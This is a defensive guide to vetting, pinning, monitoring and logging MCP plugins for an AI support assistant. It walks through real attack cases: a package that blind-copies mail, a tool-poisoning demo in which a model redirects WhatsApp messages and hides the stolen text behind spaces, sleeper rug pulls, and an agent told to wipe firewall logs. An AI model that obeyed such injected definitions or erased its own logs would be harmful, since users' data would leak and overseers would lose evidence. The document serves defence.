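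Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the Postmark-MCP package worked perfectly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September 2025 and lists password reset links, invoices and customer data among the exposed material. The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer, but copies already installed remained compromised.

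Nobody knows how much mail the developer received. SC Media reports 1,500 downloads a week and ThaiCERT reports more than 1,643 in total, which can both be right only if most of the downloads came in a single week. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports that Koi used the weekly downloads to estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were exposed, and adds that the real figure may be smaller.

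Careful first-time vetting would have stopped this package. The developer used a real name and had other legitimate projects, but Postmark's *Security Alert* states that Postmark had nothing to do with the package and never published its MCP server on npm. A reviewer who started at Postmark's website would have found no link to the package. But the method doesn't depend on impersonation, since a genuine publisher or someone who stole the publisher's password could add the same line of code.

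The support company's other controls would have missed the blind copy. An employee approves the recipient and the text, and the host application checks the recipient, but the plugin adds the blind copy after the call has left the host application. The plugin can do this without any change to its tool definition. Pinning the plugin to version 1.0.15 would have kept out the line of code that adds the copy. Comparing the mail provider's delivery log with the approved mails each day would have revealed an extra recipient on every mail.

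Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advised anyone who had used the package since mid-September to assume they had been exposed, uninstall the package, replace every credential sent through it and search their mail logs for blind-copied messages.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

In the same year, Invariant Labs showed how a plugin can turn malicious through its tool definition. The researchers connected an assistant to whatsapp-mcp, a trusted MCP server that reads and sends WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's MCP server that offered a "random fact of the day".

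1. The user approved the fact tool, which was harmless at that point.

2. The second time the assistant loaded the attacker's server, the server supplied a different definition. The researchers' notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describe this as a deliberate delay. The new definition contained instructions about how to use the WhatsApp plugin.

3. The user asked the assistant to send a WhatsApp message. In the account in Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the user's message history.

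4. The assistant displayed the message before sending it, but a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text out of view. In a program that hides its scroll bars, the user saw nothing unusual.

In the demonstration, the WhatsApp plugin never changed. An operator who watched only the plugins with access to private data would have missed the change in another plugin, so operators have to compare the definitions of every plugin, including trivial ones. The demonstration is weak evidence of how often a current model would obey an altered definition.

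MCP lets a server announce that its tool list has changed. Kayssel's *MCP Security* reports that the announcement triggers no new approval, version check or hash check. The host application receives the complete new definitions, so it can do the checking itself.

### From pin to release

The support company uses the following procedure for every plugin.

1. It pins the code. For a plugin on its own machines, the company stores the package that the reviewer read on its own server, along with its hash, and installs only from there. It does the same for the libraries that the plugin needs. A version number alone is a weaker pin, because it doesn't prove that two files are identical.

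2. It stores the full text of each tool definition. A hash reveals that something has changed, but only the stored text shows what. The hash has to cover the name, the description, every parameter and the declared structure of the results. The sample code in Understanding Data's *MCP Tool Poisoning* hashes only the description, which would miss a new parameter. Willison reproduces a malicious tool for adding two numbers with a third parameter, `sidenote`, that carries off the contents of a private file.

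3. It compares the definitions every time the host application fetches a tool list. A new tool counts as a difference, and so does a tool with the same name as another plugin's. The comparison must use the text that the reviewer read. Some programs simply store whatever arrives at the first connection, so they would protect a definition that was malicious from the start.

4. It suspends the tool if anything differs. The host application leaves the tool out of the model's input and refuses calls to it. A warning would be more convenient, but most people would click it away. Suspension has a real cost when a publisher corrects a spelling mistake at midnight and the assistant can't send mail until morning.

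5. A reviewer reads the difference alongside the other plugins' definitions, asks the publisher for the reason and repeats the sandbox trial. For code, comparing two versions is much easier than reading the whole package again. The blind copy in `postmark-mcp` was a single line, and it would have stood out in a comparison with version 1.0.15.

6. A second person approves or refuses the change and completes the change record.

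7. The company releases the change in stages, first to two of its forty employees. They send about 20 mails a day. If a fault affected one mail in a hundred, three days of this would have a 45% chance of including at least one affected mail. A staged release therefore catches common faults and misses most rare ones, and it won't catch a plugin that waits for a particular date.

8. It keeps a way back. The previous package stays on the company's server because the registry may delete its own copy. The company also marks old versions with known flaws, so that nobody restores one in a hurry.

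If each of the five plugins changed its definitions once a month, the company would have 60 changes a year to review. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 30 hours. A company with fifty plugins would need 300 hours, which is a good reason to have fewer plugins.

### A change to the mail sender

On Monday 23 November 2026, the automatic comparison finds a new definition for `send_mail`. Minus signs mark the lines of old text, and plus signs mark the new lines.

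```
  send_mail
-   Sends an email from the support address.
+   Sends an email from the support address. If the conversation
+   names an account manager, copy that person in.
    recipient   the customer's address
    subject     the subject line
    body        the text of the email
+   cc          further addresses (optional)
```

The publisher probably added the new sentence in good faith, as a convenience for its other customers, who have account managers. At the support company, it would create a vulnerability, because anyone can write a ticket that names an "account manager" and the host application checks only the `recipient` field. The company therefore accepts the new version but withholds the new sentence and the new field from the model.

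| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 2026-031 |
| Component | Mail sender, definition of `send_mail` |
| Found | 23 November 2026, 08:02, by automatic comparison; last match at 07:47 |
| Before | Version 3.2.0; definition hash `7c1e…` |
| After | Version 3.3.0; definition hash `b94a…` |
| What changed | One sentence about account managers; an optional `cc` field |
| Reason | Requests from other customers, according to the publisher's reply of 23 November |
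| Risk | Text in a ticket could add a recipient that the host application doesn't check |
| Decision | Accept 3.3.0; give the model the old text and fields; refuse any call that contains `cc` |
| Reviewer and approver | A support engineer and the support operations manager, both by name |
| Tests | 30 mails to a test mailbox, five of them based on tickets with a false account manager; no copies sent |
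| Release | Two employees on 24 November; all forty on 27 November |
| How to undo | Disconnect the plugin, revoke its token at the mail provider, send mail by hand |

The "found" field has two times because the company knows only that the definition changed between them. The publisher may have changed its code days earlier. The real record would contain the full hashes and links to both stored texts, so a later reader could repeat the comparison.

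The last field doesn't list a return to version 3.2.0 as an option, because the publisher no longer runs that version. Undoing a change to a remote plugin usually means working without the plugin. Until 27 November, 38 employees copy the assistant's drafts into their ordinary mail program.

The record also adds to the version history. Everybody used 3.2.0 until 08:02 on 23 November, nobody could use the plugin for the rest of that day, two employees had 3.3.0 from the 24th, and the others got it on the 27th. A history that gave one version per day would be wrong for the 23rd to the 26th. The history should also list the versions of the standing instructions and the model over the same period, since an investigator will want to know which combination produced a bad mail. Log entries can then refer to a version by its number.

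The company's own changes need the same record. If an employee edits the standing instructions on the afternoon of the 24th and the assistant starts promising refunds on the 25th, the new mail sender will get the blame unless the edit is also on record.

### Changes behind an unchanged definition

A publisher can change what a remote plugin does without changing its definition. PolicyLayer calls this a "sleeper rug pull". A rug pull is an attack in which a plugin becomes malicious after it has gained trust. The plugin may work as expected until it has handled a certain number of calls, a certain date arrives, or it receives a particular argument or a signal from its author. It can then copy the arguments it receives or return text that steers the model towards another plugin.

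The operator can't pin the version of code it can't see, so it has to look for the effects of changes. The invented company's mail sender delivers through the company's own mail provider, which keeps a delivery log independent of the plugin. Comparing that log with the employees' approvals each day takes seconds. The comparison would miss a publisher that copied the text on its own servers and sent nothing extra through the mail provider. To check for such copying, the company repeats the leak test from the vetting stage every month, although a clean result is again only weak evidence.

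Some plugins have no independent record. For these, the operator relies on the contract and the publisher's reputation, and it should send the plugin only data it could tolerate losing.

### When pins and approvals fail

A marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact snapshot of its code, but the pin works only if the installing program enforces it. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that four popular coding agents that supported pinning, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, did not enforce it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never confirmed that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agents install other code without the user clicking anything, while the pin still looked intact.

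The attacker could be a dishonest author, someone who has stolen the author's account, or the new owner of an abandoned repository. The last two are plausible because AIR had earlier reported that attackers hijacked 925 skills, already in use on 134,000 agents, by taking over the repositories behind them.

The repair is small. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as one line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. The vendors' responses varied much more than the difficulty of the fix would suggest. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) checked them on 27 September:

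- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June, without mentioning the fix in the release notes.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly. AIR verified it on 12 August.
- GitHub Copilot had no reported fix.
- Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not repair Gemini CLI, because it was retiring the program.

AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's machine installs the plugins. AIR itself sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, but its technical point is sound. After a plugin is installed, any operator can therefore check it by comparing the hash of the files on the disk with the hash of the files that the reviewer read. This check doesn't rely on the agent's report of what it installed.

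In a second failure, Docker Sandboxes recorded an approval and then ignored it. The product runs coding agents in isolated virtual machines, and Docker promises that a developer's real keys never enter those machines. The agent sends requests with a placeholder, which a program outside the virtual machine replaces with the real key. A "kit", a packaged configuration for an agent, determines which web domains receive the key. The developer approves those domains once.

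Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, discovered that the program did not fully enforce this approval. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the program checked only whether the developer had approved the service, for example Anthropic, and never read the list of approved domains. An updated kit could name a different domain and receive the key with no new prompt. Docker also says, in a description reprinted in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), that the program recorded the approved destinations but did not enforce them.

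Docker introduced the fault with the approval system on 15 September and fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key, and The Hacker News knew of no attacks. On the newest version of the standard severity scale, Kennedy scores the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and Docker scores it 5.6. They disagree about whether to count harm to the account that the key gives access to.

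The log would not have helped a victim much, because it recorded the connection as allowed but did not record that a key was sent with it. The approval remained even after the developer deleted the sandbox.

An operator can test in an afternoon whether a host application requires new approval when a plugin changes. The operator approves a harmless plugin of its own, changes one detail that the approval covered, such as a destination or a parameter, and restarts the plugin. If the application doesn't prompt for approval again, plugins can run with changes that nobody approved.

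### Pinning and patching

Pins block fixes as well as bad updates. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript development kit. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), a German guide to the advisories, shows that installing the new version was enough to resolve only two of them.

| Flaw | Severity | What the fix requires |
|---|---|---|
| A server may send one client's answers to another client | High | The update and a change to the server's code |
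| A server accepts tokens meant for a different service | Medium | The update and a new check, which is off by default |
| A single request can exhaust the server's memory | High | The update and size limits, which are off by default |
| A client may pass keys and request contents to an outside domain when a server redirects it | Medium | The update |
| An experimental feature for long tasks fails to tie each task to its session | High | The update |

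The flaws affect programs that communicate over HTTP, but not local servers that use stdio. The support company's knowledge-base plugin runs on the company's own server and could have several of these flaws. If the company pins the plugin to one version and never updates it, any flaws it has will remain.

Automatic updates would also cause problems, breaking some servers and leaving other flaws open. The first flaw arises when a developer creates one server object at startup and shares it among all clients, a pattern the project's own examples recommended until the fix. The new version doesn't allow the object to be shared, so an affected server stops working until someone rebuilds it. The token and memory flaws would remain open until someone switched on the new settings. The token setting has two parts, and a developer who adds only the first locks everyone out.

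Somebody therefore has to read the advisory, whichever policy the company follows. Reading it also reveals repairs that can be made before updating. KIberblick notes that the change to the server's code closes the first flaw on old versions too, and that a developer can reject tokens meant for other services without waiting for the update. The change record for such a repair has to include the settings and the code, because a server correctly recorded as "Updated to 2.3.0" could still accept tokens meant for other services.

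Host applications need patches as much as plugins do. In September, the MCP project fixed a flaw in its Python SDK that could let a malicious server redirect the login exchange and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). An operator who pinned every plugin but left the host application on an old version of the SDK would have stayed exposed.

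#### How long to wait

A waiting period before ordinary updates gives other people time to discover a bad one. Version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` appeared on 17 September 2025, and OSV's public malware entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days later, on 26 September. A company that waited two weeks would have avoided that version, but one that waited a week would have installed it two days before the entry appeared. This is one case, and a better-hidden backdoor could go unnoticed for months. If every company waited, fewer could discover bad updates early, though security firms that scan new packages would still find some.

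Two weeks is too long to wait for a fix to a flaw that attackers already know about. The support company reviews such fixes on the day they appear, provided an independent source such as the public vulnerability catalogue confirms the flaw. Without this requirement, an attacker could avoid the wait by labelling a malicious release "urgent security fix".

This rule depends on publishers announcing their repairs. Anthropic did not announce its fix for Claude Code, so the update would have gone into the slow queue. A company that kept to its two weeks would still have had the fix by the end of June, well before AIR published the flaw in September, but a company that never processed its slow queue would have remained exposed. To prevent this, every pin at the support company expires after 30 days, when somebody has to update the plugin or renew the pin and write down why.

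Some plugins will never be patched. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install deprecated MCP servers they know from their training data, and that high-severity flaws in these servers go unpatched. Pinning such a server to a fixed version keeps the flaw in place indefinitely. The company has to replace the plugin or take over the code and repair it.

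On balance, pinning plugins to a fixed version is the better default. A bad update can reach every machine at once without the operator doing anything, whereas a known flaw comes with a warning and often an interim fix. But pinning is better only if the operator reads the advisories. A small team with no one to read them may be safer allowing automatic updates from a few publishers it trusts and using no other plugins.

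### Signed and versioned definitions

Much of this work falls on the operator because a tool definition arrives as text with no signature or fixed version number. It would help if the publisher signed each definition with a private key and the host application checked the signature with the publisher's public key. It would also help if each definition had a version number that the publisher could never reuse for different text, so that an operator could ask for 3.2.0 and recognise anything else as a change.

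A signature proves who released a text and that nobody altered it afterwards. Signing would stop an intruder who took over a server without obtaining the signing key, but not a publisher who turned malicious. The developer of `postmark-mcp`, for example, could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as 1.0.15. Versioning would make changes visible but wouldn't show whether they were harmful. Neither signing nor versioning covers the code behind a remote plugin.

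Docker supports both pinning and signing for its kits. Dupuis's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* presents a format that packages an agent's network rules and credentials as an ordinary container image, which an operator can pin. AI Engineering from Scratch's *Docker Sandboxes and Docker Agent 101* lists command-line commands for signing a kit when its author publishes it and verifying it later. In Kennedy's test, the malicious kit replaced the approved one under the same reference. Pinning the exact image should have blocked it, but a signature check would have accepted it if the same author had signed it.

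An operator can get most of the benefit of versioning for MCP tool definitions today by storing the texts and comparing their hashes, but signatures require the publisher's help. When the support company renews its contract with the mail sender's publisher, it could ask for a signed copy of each new definition and 14 days' notice of the change. A publisher with a few large customers may well agree, but the developer of a free package probably won't reply.

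## What to log and how to protect the logs

The support company's change records show which version of the mail sender each employee had on any given day, but not which mails the assistant sent, what the model had read beforehand or who approved the text. An audit log can record those details, but the company has to choose what to log before an incident, because nobody can later record a call that the software didn't log.

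### What an investigator will ask

Suppose a customer complains that an email from support contained another customer's address. Somebody at the company has to find the email and explain it, so the log needs fields that answer that person's questions.

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| When did it happen, and what came before it? | Time, entry number |
| Which other steps belong to the same request? | Trace identifier |
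| Who asked for it, and which programs acted? | User, agent, plugin |
| Which versions were in use? | Plugin, tool definition, standing instructions, model |
| What had the model read? | Source, trust level and hash of each piece of content |
| What did the model ask the plugin to do? | Tool name, parameters |
| Why did the host application let the call through? | Permission decision, approver |
| What came back? | Result and its hash |

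The host application numbers its log entries as well as timestamping them, because timestamps alone don't establish the order of events. The clocks of two machines can differ by a few seconds, and the assistant can make several calls in that time.

The host application writes a short entry just before it sends a call and the full entry when the answer arrives. If the connection breaks in between, the short entry is the only evidence of the call. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a host application that loses its connection to a remote server mid-request must resend the request with a new number. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once. A customer may therefore receive the same email twice, while a log of completed calls shows only one.

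Refused calls need log entries too. A ticket that leads the model to attempt five forbidden look-ups has done no harm yet, but the company will want to know about it.

### One complete entry

On 2 December 2026, the assistant answers a ticket about a late parcel. This is the full entry for the mail, with each hash cut to its first four digits.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 1,204,377 |
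| Time | Sent 10:14:07.312 UTC; answered 10:14:08.040 UTC |
| Trace identifier | `5d1f0c7a9e3b42688c4d71e2f6a0b935`, step `3e7a91c05b2d4f86` |
| User | Employee 217 |
| Agent | Support assistant, release 2.14, second session of the request |
| Plugin and tool | Mail sender, `send_mail` |
| Plugin version | 3.3.0, according to the publisher |
| Tool definition | Publisher's text `b94a…`; text given to the model `7c1e…` |
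| Standing instructions | Version 41 |
| Model | Exact version named in the provider's response |
| Parameters | Recipient `m.okafor@example.com`; subject "Your order 77-1043"; body `e02b…` |
| Content in the input | Category form from the first session, low trust, `c3d8…`; order record, high, `17be…`; late-parcel procedure, medium, `f620…`; carrier's tracking page, low, `0a94…` |
| Permission decision | Allowed; recipient matches the customer on the ticket; scope `mail.send` |
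| Approver | Employee 217, 10:13:52 UTC, for text `e02b…` |
| Result | Accepted; mail provider's message number 88-20417; hash `51cd…` |
| Hash of the previous entry | `9af3…` |

The tool definition has two hashes because the company accepted version 3.3.0 in November but still gives the model the old text. The hashes can also differ because of routine caching. According to the Model Context Protocol project, servers now state how long a host application may reuse a stored tool list, so the model may receive a slightly older text than the publisher currently offers. The entry has to identify the text that the model received.

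The body and the approval have the same hash, `e02b…`, which is evidence that the program sent exactly what the employee approved. The ticket is missing from the list of content because only the first session read it. An investigator can find the ticket's hash in that session's entries, which have the same trace identifier.

The list shows everything in the model's input, but not which part of it led to the call.

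### Trace identifiers

Many programs pass on the trace identifier with a web standard called Trace Context, which puts it in a field named `traceparent`. For the mail above, the field contains:

`00-5d1f0c7a9e3b42688c4d71e2f6a0b935-3e7a91c05b2d4f86-01`

The first two digits are the format version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, the next 16 identify one step, and the last two indicate whether the sender recorded that step.

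Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) software, including the official C# kit, already sent this field. The MCP project has now documented the field names and where they go in a message, so that operators can link records from different companies' software. An operator can then follow one call from the host application through the MCP server to any service the server uses, as long as every company along the way records the identifier and passes it on.

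Some plugin publishers won't record the host application's request identifiers in their own logs. The reviewer can check this during the sandbox trial by sending a request with a known identifier and asking the publisher to find it. The company's mail provider assigns its own message numbers, so the host application saves that number in the result. Without it, an employee would have to match emails to log entries by time and recipient, which is slow and sometimes ambiguous.

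Developers should not put customer numbers in `baggage`, a companion field to Trace Context for extra values that travel with the request, because every publisher along the route could receive them. The host application should generate its own identifiers and never accept one from a ticket or a plugin. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse an old identifier and mix hostile calls into the record of a legitimate request.

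### What the agencies ask for

According to the NSA, the MCP specification has only basic guidance on logging and leaves audit requirements to whoever builds the software. The agency says many implementations log nothing or record only minimal operational data, but it doesn't say how many. A minimal entry might contain only the time, the message name `tools/call` and a success code. It would show that a mail-sending tool worked at 10:14, but not who used it or where the mail went.

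The NSA wants every tool call and model call logged with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The log should also include the source information in web requests and let an investigator follow the sequence of events across sessions. The software should detect repeated or malformed requests and failed authorisations, and the operator should send the log to the system its security staff already monitor.

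The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also calls for logging which tools the agent used, what information it retrieved, and any change to its identity or privileges. Tool results must be in human-readable form, so a hash is not enough. The support company satisfies both sets of guidance by logging hashes and keeping the texts in a separate store, where it can apply stricter access rules and earlier deletion dates.

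The six agencies also recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies that their agents should generate "auditable reasoning logs". If the model wrote that it was copying in the account manager because the ticket named one, the investigator knows to check the ticket. But the agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced it. The company therefore treats this text as evidence to be checked, and relies on the parameters and results to establish what happened.

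### OpenTelemetry and other ready-made logs

Operators can use field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives programs a common format for recording what they do. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one step with a start, an end and named fields. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model. The span's name includes the name of the model the application requested, which isn't always an exact version, so the log also needs the version from the response. According to a history by the database company Greptime (2026), release 1.38 of the conventions added tool definitions and details of tool calls, and release 1.39 added MCP.

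The attribute names in the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions still change. Release 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name misses newer entries. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, still had the status "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. An operator can use them now, but each log entry should include the convention version it follows.

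A more serious gap is that the conventions do not record the agent's authority. TinyFish points out that they identify the agent by number, name and version, which helps a developer find a fault. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether those limits held. Investigators of a confused deputy attack usually know which software ran, so the investigation depends on these missing facts. The support company therefore adds its own fields for the permission decision, the approver and the trust level of each source.

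Logs may also omit the text of a conversation. An older version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, makes capturing prompts and answers optional and requires a way to switch it off, partly because of privacy and partly because of size. An operator who has never checked this setting may discover after an incident that the log contains every model call but no prompts or answers.

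MCP has its own channel for servers to send log messages to the host application, but the July 2026 version deprecates it. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that the channel still works for now, but new software should use OpenTelemetry or, for local servers, the standard error stream, a text output that the operating system gives every program. The host application has to save that stream, or the messages may be lost when the server stops. In either case, the publisher decides what its plugin reports, so these messages cannot replace the operator's own log entries.

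Vendors of host applications and model services also offer audit logs, but a product's feature list is a poor guide to what its log records. The Docker Sandboxes log, for example, left out the key that the program had sent. An operator can test a vendor's log in an hour by having an employee make one request that contains an unusual phrase, with one call approved and another refused. The employee then exports the log and tries to answer the investigator's eight questions from it.

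### Making changes visible with a hash chain

Someone who has misused the assistant, or an intruder who has reached the log server, may want to alter the record. A hash chain makes such changes detectable, because even a small change to a text produces a completely different hash. If H is the hash function and r(i) is the i-th entry, the log stores with that entry

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Each later hash covers its own log entry and the previous hash, so it depends on every earlier entry.

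Suppose an intruder edits the second of three entries to hide a recipient. The four-digit values below are invented.

| i | Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 77-1043 | `a1c4` | `a1c4` |
| 2 | Send mail to a stranger (edited to read "to the customer") | `3f90` | `d27b` |
| 3 | Read the late-parcel procedure | `88e2` | `05af` |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 2. If the intruder replaces `3f90` with `d27b`, the mismatch moves to entry 3, although nobody changed that entry's text. To hide the change, the intruder would have to replace every later hash.

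An intruder who can rewrite the log can also recompute its hashes, so the rewritten chain would be consistent. Half a year of the support assistant's entries, without the full texts, is about 22 GB, which an ordinary computer can hash in a minute or two. An intruder can also cut off the last hundred entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

The company therefore copies the latest hash and its entry number every ten minutes to an account with a different cloud provider, which the host application's administrators cannot access. If the intruder rewrites the log, the hash at that entry number no longer matches the outside copy. The intruder can change only the entries written since the last copy without being noticed. At 20,000 calls a day, that is about 140 entries on average, and more during office hours.

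A chain detects tampering but cannot restore the original text, so the company also needs a second copy of the log. Nor can the chain detect errors the host application made when it wrote the log, such as omitting a call or recording the wrong employee.

### Why agents must not write to their own logs

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. It describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

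An attacker who hides instructions in a ticket could make the same request. If the agent can alter the log, one successful injection can both cause the harm and remove the evidence. Adding entries can be as damaging as deleting them, since a false record that employee 217 approved an email would lead investigators to the wrong person.

In the support assistant, ordinary software in the host application writes every entry, and none of the model's tools can reach the log. The host application sends the entries to a separate server, using a credential that can add entries but cannot read, change or delete them. Coding agents often run with all of a developer's rights, which lets them edit a log file on the developer's laptop, so each entry has to be sent off the machine immediately.

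The model still influences the log's contents because it writes the logged parameters. In a plain text log, any text after a line break in a subject line could look like a new entry. A structured format that encodes line breaks prevents this.

The six agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. The company lets a scheduled job delete entries after their normal retention period, but the support operations manager and someone from outside the support team must review and approve any other deletion.

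The company also has to decide whether the assistant should keep working when the log server is down. Continuing without a record would give an attacker a reason to disable the server first. The company stops all outgoing mail and customer look-ups during an outage. Searches of the knowledge base continue, and the host application sends the log entries for these searches later.

### How much to keep

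The assistant makes 20,000 calls a day, or 3.6 million in 180 days. The storage needed depends mostly on how much text the company keeps with each call.

| Contents | Size per call | Per day | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields and hashes | 6 KB | 120 MB | 21.6 GB |
| Fields and full text | 60 KB | 1.2 GB | 216 GB |
| Fields and full text, with repeated text stored once | 20 KB | 400 MB | 72 GB |

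The last row assumes that 40 KB of each call's text is repeated. Every model input contains the same standing instructions and tool definitions, plus everything from earlier in the session. The company can store each text once, under its hash, and refer to it from every log entry that includes it. This is one way to follow the six agencies' advice to use storage-efficient logging without losing critical information.

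At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing even 216 GB costs less than $5 a month, so this company has no reason to keep less to save on storage. An operator with a thousand times as many calls would need 216 terabytes, at more than $4,000 a month, and would have to be more selective.

#### Sampling

Recording only a sample of requests is a bad way to keep an audit log. If one email among 400 leaked an address, a 1% sample would probably not include it. Teams that monitor performance often sample this way because one request in a hundred is enough to measure average delays.

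Sampling individual calls is even worse. If each call has a 10% chance of being logged, a request of five calls would be logged in full only once in 100,000 cases. The company records every call in its audit log and samples only its performance data. The developers have to check that the audit log isn't sampled, because monitoring software may use the last two digits of `traceparent` to decide which steps to keep.

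#### Full text or hashes

Logging only a hash is enough when someone else still has the text. If a customer complains about an email and forwards it, the company can compare its hash with the logged one to confirm that the assistant sent those exact words. But the company cannot recover the text of last month's version of a web page from a hash, and the page may have changed since.

This suggests keeping text longer if it would be harder to recover. The company keeps copies of web pages, tool definitions and plugins' error messages for the full 180 days, because it doesn't control the originals and they usually contain little personal data. It keeps the text of tickets, customer records and emails for 30 days. After that, an investigator can check a surviving copy in the ticket system or the mailbox against the hash.

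Thirty days would be too short a retention period for the entries themselves. The approval fault in Docker Sandboxes existed for 76 days, so on the day of the fix, an operator who kept entries for 30 days could examine only the last month of it. When the company suspects an incident, it pauses all scheduled deletion until the investigation ends.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

A support assistant's audit log contains details of what hundreds of customers bought, where they live and what they complained about. It also records how forty employees spend their working day. The log would be more convenient for a thief than the systems it covers, because it collects their contents in one place. The company gives three people access to the log, and a second log records each time one of them opens an entry.

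Hashing doesn't make personal data anonymous. A six-digit customer number has only a million possible values, and a computer can hash all of them in about a second and look for a match. The company therefore adds a long random value to each customer text before hashing it and keeps that value with the text in the separate store, so that someone who has only the log can't test guesses.

The random value also makes it possible to erase a customer's data without breaking the hash chain. A customer may have a right to erasure, but removing a log entry would break the chain, so the company instead deletes the text and its random value from the store. The hash stays in the log, where it keeps the chain valid and reveals nothing practical about the customer. The recipient's address in the sample entry stays readable, however, because the company most needs to find incidents involving wrong recipients.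 A company that receives many erasure requests might move the address into the store too.

With this method, identical texts no longer have identical hashes, so once the texts are gone, nobody can search the log for other tickets with the same hidden instruction. The company uses plain hashes for web pages and tool definitions, which still allow this kind of search.

The log should never contain passwords, keys or access tokens. Instead of the token itself, the host application records its scope and an internal reference number, which is enough to revoke the right token. Customers sometimes paste a password or a card number into a ticket. A filter can remove secrets with a recognisable format, but it has to run before the host application writes the entry, because correcting the entry later would break the chain. To test the filter, an employee sends a ticket with an invented card number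 and then searches every log for it, including the plugins' logs.

Stored tickets are still dangerous when a language model reads them. The six agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis of logs, and many companies will use a language model for the automated part. A hidden instruction in a logged ticket can then reach this second model, which has access to the whole log. That model should have no plugins that can send or change anything.

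### Log files that strangers could read

Plugins also write logs, often in places the operator doesn't know about. The best evidence comes from WordPress, ordinary web software that runs about 41% of all websites. In *Plug 'n' Pray*, Neef (2026) had an AI agent read the code of the 300 most-installed WordPress plugins and, where it found logging, try to trigger it on a fresh test site. The agent completed the analysis for 287 plugins and found that 62 of them wrote a total of 81 log files. Neef checked the findings by hand and reproduced 79, with slight discrepancies in the other two.

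On a default installation, outsiders could read none of the 81 files. But 22 had names an attacker could guess and no adequate barrier to reading them. They were safe only because the plugins don't create them until somebody switches on logging or changes a setting in the code. People tend to switch on detailed logging after something has gone wrong, and with these plugins, doing so could make the details public. Another eight files had names that were hard to guess but would become visible if the web server listed the folder's contents.

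Some protections also depend on the type of web server. Of the 81 files, 41% had a rule in an `.htaccess` file, which works on Apache but not on NGINX, another common server. Neef tested only Apache.

The study covers popular plugins, whose developers may be more careful than most, and did not assess how sensitive the logs' contents were. Neef cites two earlier leaks that give some idea of how sensitive they can be. One mail plugin's log exposed the token for resetting an administrator's password, and a log disclosure in another, Post SMTP, put 400,000 websites at risk of takeover in 2025. An assistant's mail plugin handles the same kind of message.

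Neef recommends keeping log files out of the folder that the web server makes public. The support company runs the knowledge-base plugin on its own server, so it keeps that plugin's logs outside the public folder and adds their location to the inventory. It asks the mail sender's publisher what it logs, who can read the logs and when it deletes them. An operator with many local plugins could also repeat Neef's analysis, which cost an average of $0.91 per plugin.

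### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU product rules, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and releases it under their own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally.

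| Provision | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring after the system's release. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other providers have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

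The retention duties cover only logs under the deployer's control, not records on a remote plugin publisher's servers. An investigator may need those records, so the deployer should ask for a retention period in the contract. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

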